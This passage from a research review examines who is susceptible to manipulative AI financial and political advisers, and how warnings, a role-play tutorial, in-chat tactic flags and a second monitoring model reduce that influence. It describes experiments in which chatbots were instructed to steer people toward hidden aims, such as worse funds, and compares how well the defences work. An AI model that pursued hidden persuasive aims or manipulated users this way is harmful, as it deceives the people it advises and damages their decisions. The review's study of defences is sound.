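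The separate results for self-ratings and test scores explain more than the gap between the two does. Each standard deviation increase in test score went with about 24% lower odds of losing money, and this didn't differ detectably with interest in AI. Higher self-ratings went with 18% lower odds among people uninterested in AI, but with almost no difference among interested people (0.82 × 1.24 = 1.02). Confidence therefore didn't go with more losses in either group. The researchers analysed self-ratings and test scores in separate models, so their results can't show how confidence relates to losses among people with the same test score.

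### Why the survey cannot show that AI caused or prevented losses

Respondents didn't need to have used AI to take part in the survey. They reported whether they were interested in AI advice in 2024, when many would have been guessing what it was like. The fraud question covered all scams, online or not, without separating out those that involved AI.

The order of events is also unclear. Someone who has just lost money to a scam may become wary of new financial tools, which would make interest in AI look protective. People who are interested in AI may also be generally better at using technology, and the survey analysis did not adjust for that.

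The choice of respondents could create the link by itself, because only people who knew that someone had tried to defraud them were asked about losses. Suppose fraudsters target 100 people who are interested in AI and 100 who are not, and 30 in each group lose money and realise it. Among the 70 in each group who lose nothing, 60 interested people but only 30 uninterested people recognise the attempt as fraud. The survey would then record losses for 30 of 90 interested people (33%) and 30 of 60 uninterested people (50%), although both groups were equally likely to lose money.

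### An adviser that sometimes stays silent

An experiment can avoid these problems, at least when measuring the adviser's effect. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, the randomised study of withheld advice discussed earlier, participants each made eight decisions on topics such as credit cards, debt and retirement. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice.

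The two groups received slightly different advice between the third and sixth decisions. The selective adviser twice displayed "No advice available", at random, while the other adviser instead twice recommended a good option whatever the person had chosen. On the last two decisions, both advisers recommended a good option the person had not picked, and the researchers counted how many people switched to it.

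People who rated their expertise highly accepted far less advice than others when the adviser always spoke. The selective adviser raised acceptance by 15 percentage points among these 115 people and had no clear effect on the rest.

The selective adviser's silence seems to have kept confident people from ignoring advice. When their first answer was wrong, they accepted advice at similar rates in both groups before the advisers began to differ (61% and 57%). Afterwards, the rate was 67% with the selective adviser and 41% with the constant one. This comparison rests on only 182 answers. The constant adviser may also have put people off by suggesting a switch from one good option to another, though the researchers looked for signs of this and found none.

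The researchers attribute the change to mental effort. Confident people reported less effort with the selective adviser, at 2.1 out of 5 compared with 2.6. But the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose.

They also conclude that people's belief in their competence matters, rather than their actual competence, because the effect of silence did not differ with accuracy on the decisions. They may be right, but accuracy over at most eight decisions is a noisy measure, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

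All the advice was good, so the experiment measured acceptance of good advice rather than susceptibility to manipulation. Confident people may be just as reluctant to take bad advice, which would protect them, or they may be good at telling good advice from bad. The result suggests that their reluctance can change, and a company that wanted confident customers to follow its chatbot might do better by having it offer advice less often.

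### Age, education and income in an experiment on dark patterns

Studies of dark patterns, an older form of online manipulation that uses interfaces built to steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, have produced conflicting findings. A 2021 experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz found less educated people more susceptible, but a 2020 study by Di Geronimo and colleagues found that the ability to spot dark patterns had no clear relation to age, employment or education.

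*Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people in the UK who thought they were reviewing the website of a new investment product called BeanStocks. Participants first answered questions about themselves, including four on financial knowledge. After the review, a pop-up offered them the product, with a minimum investment of £10. Anyone who accepted went to a payment page, where they could choose an amount or cancel. The product did not exist, and the researchers told participants this before anyone paid.

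The researchers randomly assigned people to a neutral offer or one of three dark patterns. "False hierarchy" showed the reject button in faint grey. "Roach motel" left the reject button out of the first two screens. "Confirm shaming" required people to click a statement that they didn't care about securing their future in order to decline. A fourth design had a technical fault, and excluding it left 1,790 people for the main analysis.

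| Offer | People | Accepted the offer | Chose an amount to invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 443 | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| False hierarchy | 457 | 70.5% | 15.1% |
| Roach motel | 439 | 61.3% | 9.6% |
| Confirm shaming | 451 | 55.4% | 11.3% |

All three designs raised acceptance, but only false hierarchy clearly raised the share who went on to choose an amount.

Neither income nor education clearly changed these effects. Taken together, the dark patterns raised acceptance by about 14 percentage points. The estimated effect was 1.1 points smaller for each step up a ten-step income scale (standard error 1.1), and it differed by 0.1 points for each step on a six-level education scale (standard error 2.1).

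These results are imprecise. An income five steps higher, such as £4,001–£5,000 a month rather than £1,001–£1,500, would mean an effect about 5.5 points smaller, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points smaller to 5 points larger. The experiment therefore rules out a very large difference between richer and poorer people, but not one as large as the average effect.

Age did matter, but the direction depended on the dark pattern. The effect of false hierarchy and confirm shaming on acceptance grew by about 0.5 points with each year of age, while the effect of roach motel shrank by about 0.4 points, although the roach motel result was only marginally significant. Half a point a year adds up to 15 points over 30 years, though Zac and colleagues describe older people as slightly more susceptible. They suggest that roach motel works by exhausting people's patience, and older participants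 reported being more patient. None of the age differences was statistically significant at the payment stage.

If that explanation is right, whether older people are easier to manipulate may depend on the tactic. Exposure also varies with age, since younger investors are far more likely to have used AI for investment information.

Financial literacy did not protect people either. It had no clear relation to how much the dark patterns affected acceptance, and in some analyses they had slightly more effect on financially literate people at the payment stage. Perhaps these people were already more interested in an investment product. Financial knowledge is also less useful against a greyed-out button, which contains no argument to check, than against a chatbot's false claim about fees.

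### Whether the same people fall for different deceptions

Even if age and income do little to predict who is vulnerable, some people could still be easy to deceive in general. Sarno and Allan (2026), in *Untangling the Web of Deceit*, asked a representative sample to judge whether emails, text messages, news headlines, social media accounts and voicemails were deceptive or legitimate. Some participants saw the five kinds of item in random order, and others saw them in separate blocks. Participants also completed measures of digital literacy and cognitive reflection.

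People who struggled to tell real from fake in one domain tended to struggle in the others. Those with higher cognitive reflection and digital literacy did better, though Sarno and Allan found the advantage modest. Switching between domains made people slower.

Telling real from fake is different from being suspicious. Suppose two people each judge 20 scams and 20 genuine messages. One flags 18 of the scams but also 16 of the genuine messages. The other flags 14 scams and only 4 genuine messages. The first person catches more scams, but the second is much better at telling scams from genuine messages. Someone who distrusts every chatbot is like the first person and rejects good advice along with the bad.

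Some of the consistency across domains might come from carelessness, because people who click at random do badly on all five tasks. Participants also knew that some items were deceptive, whereas a saver who consults a chatbot usually has no such warning.

People may share a weakness and still do worse at some tasks than others. *Framing Digital Inauthenticity* compared phishing messages with AI-generated faces and found that people may be worse at detecting the faces. Risk literacy (the ability to understand probabilities) and cognitive reflection may each help people spot fake faces. Nobody has yet shown that a person's score on tasks like these predicts how much a manipulative chatbot influences them.

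### Whom the law treats as vulnerable

European law defines vulnerability mainly by a person's circumstances. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans two related practices, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the bans' shared aim as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, whoever the target is. Article 5(1)(b), quoted in a commentary on Oxford University Press's blog (2024), covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only where the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

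Low numeracy, low financial literacy and low AI literacy are not on the list. They might count indirectly if they result from something on the list, such as a disability that makes numbers hard to follow. A well-paid graduate who has never understood percentages would probably have to rely on the general ban.

According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, authorities enforcing that ban should ask whether a technique is likely to impair the decisions of the average member of the group it affects. They may consider specific people instead when the manipulation is highly personalised, as it could easily be in a chat.

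The Commission borrows this test from consumer law, which defines the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The EU's Court of Justice clarified in 2024 that such a consumer may still have cognitive biases. Authorities also don't have to prove that a technique misled a minimum percentage of people.

Vulnerability also matters when authorities assess harm. The European Commission notes that harm which is minor for most people might be significant for children, older people or people with disabilities. Who suffers more from following bad advice is a separate question from who is more likely to follow it.

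### Protecting particular groups or everyone

The case for protecting particular groups is strongest on the second question. Losing £500 may leave a poor investor unable to pay the rent, while a wealthy one may just have to skip a holiday, even if the same chatbot persuaded them equally easily. In the fraud survey, people with incomes under $15,000 also had 57% higher odds of losing money than those earning $50,000 to $75,000, while those earning $300,000 or more had 68% lower odds. Some forms of help, such as free sessions with a human adviser, are too expensive to offer to everyone.

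One argument for protecting everyone is that manipulation has large average effects. False hierarchy, a dark pattern, raised acceptance by 22 percentage points in a broad sample, and manipulative chatbots have moved people by 30 points or more. Zac and colleagues also cite Stango and Zinman, who found that the typical US consumer showed 10 of 17 decision-making biases, and that biases varied more within the most educated group than between the most and least educated. Zac and colleagues favour broad bans on dark patterns, such as the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, with extra protection for some groups.

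Protecting only a vulnerable minority could miss most of the people harmed. Suppose one person in five belongs to a vulnerable group, and bad advice leads 30% of this group and 20% of everyone else into a bad choice they would otherwise have avoided. In a population of 1,000, that is 60 people in the group and 160 outside it, so even fully protecting the group would leave out 73% of the people harmed.

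The better policy probably depends on what the protection takes away from the people it covers. A ban on secretly instructing a chatbot to promote a worse fund takes nothing useful away from savers, so there is little reason to limit it to some of them. But restrictions on AI advice itself would also block good advice, and in the fund experiment the people who chose worst on their own had the most to gain from good advice.

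Targeting customers by skill instead of age or income would fit the evidence on financial literacy a little better, but companies would have to test their customers first. They could use the scores to give clearer explanations to customers who struggle with percentages, or to decide whom to sell expensive funds to.

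## Can teaching or warning people make them harder to manipulate?

Warnings, lessons and live alerts have all made people harder for an AI to persuade, at least within a single session. It is less clear whether these measures help people tell good advice from bad or just make them resist all AI advice.

These experiments also help test whether knowledge itself protects people, because a correlation between knowledge and resistance could instead reflect education or a cautious temperament. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, an experiment on chatbots that acted warm and understanding, people with higher AI literacy checked the AI's output more. But literacy did not significantly change how much the chatbot's manner affected them, and the researchers decline to conclude that literacy caused the checking.

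Researchers can get round this problem by teaching a random half of their participants and comparing the two halves.

### A short warning before the conversation

The simplest lesson is a warning. In September 2026, Orchinik and Rand tested one that was under 60 words long in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. It told people that language models make honest mistakes but can also have other motives, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

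The researchers ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. Participants rated their views before and after a conversation of at least three exchanges, and a randomly chosen group read the warning first. The model argued against each person's initial position, or in a random direction if that position was near the middle.

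The warning cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). This reduction did not differ detectably between topics or between factual and emotional arguments.

The effect was small in absolute terms. On a scale from 0 to 100, views moved about 8.4 points without a warning, and the warning reduced that movement by about 2.1 points. These figures suggest a cut of roughly a quarter, although the comparison is crude because the two averages weight the experiments differently. The "one-half" figure therefore depends on the method of averaging. Some of the 8.4 points was probably not persuasion, since extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer twice. A warning cannot prevent that drift, so it may have removed more than a quarter of the real persuasion.

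Some people in the second experiment were also told which way the model would argue. Their views moved 3.5 points less than those of people without a warning, compared with 3.2 points less for the general warning alone. Naming the direction had no detectable additional effect, although the data are compatible with a difference of about 3 points either way. People may have worked out the direction once the model started arguing.

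Orchinik and Rand based their warning on the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994 to explain how consumers cope with persuasion. In this model, a message takes on a different meaning for people once they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them. For example, a saver who recognises praise for a fund as sales talk may ask what the seller has left out instead of accepting the praise as neutral information. A general warning could work by helping people recognise such attempts.

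But recognizing manipulation may not be enough to resist it, since disclosure had little effect in the fund and sponsored-book experiments. In a political discussion, people at least have their own opinion to rely on.

Warnings also failed in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side, and their views moved towards that side. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people both before and after the task and that "nothing helped". Autocomplete may be harder to resist than a chatbot because its suggestions continue people's own sentences and so don't feel like someone else's argument.

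How much Orchinik and Rand's warning taught people is also uncertain. Many participants probably already knew that a company can give a chatbot instructions, and the warning may just have reminded them at the right moment. If so, someone could know a lot about AI and still follow manipulative advice when they didn't think about who might have instructed the chatbot. Researchers could test this by giving the warning a week before the conversation instead of immediately before.

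### A lesson in how language models work

Another approach is to let people practise. Inoculation theory, which William McGuire developed in 1961, holds that people who encounter a weakened argument become more resistant to stronger ones, much as a vaccine uses a weakened germ to build immunity. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies the theory to AI and argues that people need to experience AI's failures, because learning facts about AI is not enough.

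LLMimic, the role-playing tutorial that Fan and colleagues published in April 2026, offers some of this experience in about 15 minutes. Participants play a language model in three stages of training. They predict the next word of a text, then imitate good answers to questions, and finally pick the answer in each pair that would earn a higher reward. They also see examples of stereotypes and manipulation, and write persuasive messages themselves. The comparison group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

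Each of the 274 US participants then talked to one of three AI agents. The payments were imaginary, though the researchers asked people to treat them as real.

| What the agent wanted | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| A donation to Save the Children | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money for no particular cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| A booking at a featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
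| All three agents combined | 59.4% | 48.2% |

The tutorial cut the odds of persuasion by 42% after adjustment for people's background (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). The combined gap of 11 percentage points slightly overstates the effect, because more of the tutorial group happened to get the agent that persuaded fewest people. With the same mix of agents in both groups, the gap would be about 9 points. None of the three differences was statistically significant on its own, and the overall result was only just significant, so the study needs repeating with more people.

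The tutorial also raised self-rated AI literacy, but neither these ratings nor trust in AI predicted who gave in to the agents or accounted for the tutorial's effect.

Answers to the individual questions suggest why. People who had done the tutorial rated their ability to explain how AI is trained at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.4 in the video group. They also felt better able to choose tools for programming an AI, though it seems doubtful that they learned this in 15 minutes. But their ratings for noticing and preventing AI's influence on their everyday decisions were only about 0.1 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The scale therefore mostly picked up a gain in general understanding, even though people had also become harder to persuade.

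This is a reason not to use such a scale to find out who is vulnerable. It is weaker evidence that knowledge doesn't matter, because the study did not fully test what people had learned. The tutorial may also have worked by making people suspicious, since it had just shown them how AI can manipulate.

One background question did predict who gave in. People whose work or study more often involved selling, negotiating or promoting ideas were more likely to give in, with odds about 26% higher for each point on a seven-point scale. On a simple reading of the persuasion knowledge model, their experience should have protected them. They may have been more willing to donate or take a recommendation anyway. The study cannot rule this out because all its agents tried to persuade.

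### Flagging manipulation during the conversation

A warning or lesson before a chat relies on people remembering it. DISARM, the interface that Smith and colleagues tested in October 2026, instead points out manipulative tactics as they appear. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM shows a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it puts a small tag on each reply that applies emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When people click on a reply, DISARM highlights the relevant words, names the tactic and describes the hidden aim it may serve. People can also open a summary at any time to see how many replies have been flagged.

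The flags cut movement towards the chatbot's aim by 78%. People who saw them also rated the advice as more biased (5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.3) and were less inclined to act on it.

However, most of them did not confront the chatbot. The researchers classified all 1,927 messages from the 238 people with flags. About 40% of the messages offered no resistance, 28% disputed the substance of the advice, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. People who resisted less moved further towards the chatbot's aim, though this may only mean that people who are hard to persuade argue more.

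The flags were unusually accurate because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. A real company with a hidden aim would not disclose its chatbot's tactics. Smith and colleagues also tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, but their classifier's labels barely matched those of human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. The notice also revealed what the researchers thought of the chatbot, so some participants may have given the answer they thought was expected.

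*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings that do not rely on the manipulator's cooperation. A second language model read the conversation and privately warned the user, without seeing the AI adviser's instructions or reasoning. The second model was weaker than the adviser (Gemini 2.5 Flash monitoring Gemini 3 Flash). The 120 participants each made four decisions, including which of three funds to buy and which of two candidates to hire. They chose the option the manipulative adviser was steering them towards 65.4% of the time without the second model and 30.4% of the time with it. The fall was largest for the choice of fund, at 45 percentage points.

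Before the conversations, this study also measured several of the traits discussed earlier. Participants reported how often they used chatbots and rated their technical skills, then answered one question on diversification and one on probability. The researchers collected these answers so that some advisers could tailor their arguments, not to find out who resisted. The tailoring made no detectable difference. With one question per skill and only 120 people, the data would probably be of little use for studying who resisted.

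### More discerning or only more sceptical?

Teaching or warning people makes them more discerning only if it reduces the influence of bad advice more than that of good advice, so researchers have to test it on both. Orchinik and Rand did not include an honest adviser, and neither did Smith and colleagues.

Orchinik and Rand measured general trust in AI, which fell by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points on a 100-point scale. They take this as a sign that the warning was fairly well targeted. But the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 2.4 points, which is as large as the warning's average effect on political views. People might also trust AI as much as before and still discount an accurate answer.

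In the study by Wachowiak and colleagues, each participant met two manipulative advisers and two honest ones. The second model reduced manipulation by 35 percentage points and good decisions with honest advisers by 8.6 points. This is evidence of discernment, but false alarms can still outweigh the benefit if most advisers are honest. If good and bad decisions matter equally and a share *m* of advisers is manipulative, the second model prevents 35*m* bad decisions in every 100 conversations and loses 8.6(1 − *m*) good ones. The two are equal when *m* is about 0.2, so on these figures the alerts are worth having only if more than about one adviser in five is manipulative.

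The true threshold may be lower, because losing some of the "good" decisions did no harm. For example, when a coding assistant had a legitimate reason to ask for access to a folder, users who saw an alert typically offered to send only the files it needed. The false alarms were more worrying in the investment task, where the second model sometimes flagged an honest broker's interest in the best expected return as a sign of manipulation.

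A warning can also make accurate information less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to GPT-4.1 about an economic belief they held that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed the model to correct the belief without deception or invented evidence. Before the conversation, some people read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Others read a stronger version that also described the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

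Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was 23% smaller with the milder warning and 28% smaller with the stronger one. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, and afterwards they trusted AI slightly less. The researchers found no sign that these effects depended on how much people said they knew about the topic or how much they had trusted AI beforehand.

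The wording of the warning seems to matter. Another group read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them, with no mention of a party. The model corrected this group's beliefs significantly more than those of people who read either partisan warning. Orchinik and Rand's warning also named no party, but it suggested that the model might have a motive, so it is hard to predict how that warning would affect accurate corrections.

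The LLMimic results give some evidence of both general scepticism and discernment. Fewer people gave to the charity after the tutorial, which suggests general scepticism, though that difference could be due to chance. Those who did give offered more than donors in the video group ($72 compared with $63), while those who paid the agent with no cause gave it less ($43 compared with $61). That looks like discernment, but only 11 people in each group paid that agent. The hotel agent is hard to classify because the researchers counted it as ethical, but it often used one-sided information and true or false claims of scarcity, so resisting it may have been sensible.

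*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that brief tips on visual flaws helped people spot fake images without making them doubt real ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that short training by experts even made analysts better at recognising real images. But biased advice may contain no visible error comparable to a malformed hand in a fake image.

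Explaining persuasive tactics can backfire. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which people who read ChatGPT's analyses of persuasion strategies became less accurate at identifying misinformation.

### Educating users or restricting advisers

Supporters of education and warnings can point out that both methods work wherever people encounter a persuasive AI, including one run by a fraudster who ignores the law. They also suit politics, where many people would object to a government deciding which views a chatbot may argue for. A short warning costs almost nothing and leaves the decision to the user.

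The main objection is that a lot of manipulation still works. About half of the attitude change remained despite Orchinik and Rand's warning, and manipulative advisers still succeeded in three out of ten cases when a second model monitored them. The benefits may also fade. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* cites an evaluation in which Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' judgement by 26.5% at first but had no lasting effect. The main experiments on AI advisers measured their results in the same session, so they don't show whether the benefits last.

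Smith and colleagues argue that users should not be solely responsible for resisting manipulation. They want a chatbot to drop its hidden aim when a user objects. They also worry that an interface full of alerts could lead people to think it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system, when sometimes the best protection is to leave.

Rules on AI advisers make the companies that build them responsible for preventing bad advice. Greubel and colleagues propose screening out dominated recommendations, such as the worse fund in their experiment. Software could compare the two funds with simple arithmetic before the customer saw the advice. Such a rule would protect people who ignore warnings or cannot compare fees themselves. It would also avoid excessive scepticism, because a dominated option is never good advice.

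The rule covers few decisions. In most experiments on manipulative advice, no option was strictly worse than another. For example, people chose between a steady fund and a riskier one. Real products also differ in many ways, so a company could add a small benefit to an expensive fund and argue that it was no longer strictly worse. The check would also need accurate details about the customer, because the better fund in the experiment depended on how much someone invested.

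A broader ban on secretly instructing a chatbot to favour a product would cover more cases, but regulators would need access to those instructions or some way to infer them from the chatbot's behaviour. Fraudsters would ignore both rules, so people would still need to recognise the fraudsters' bad advice themselves.
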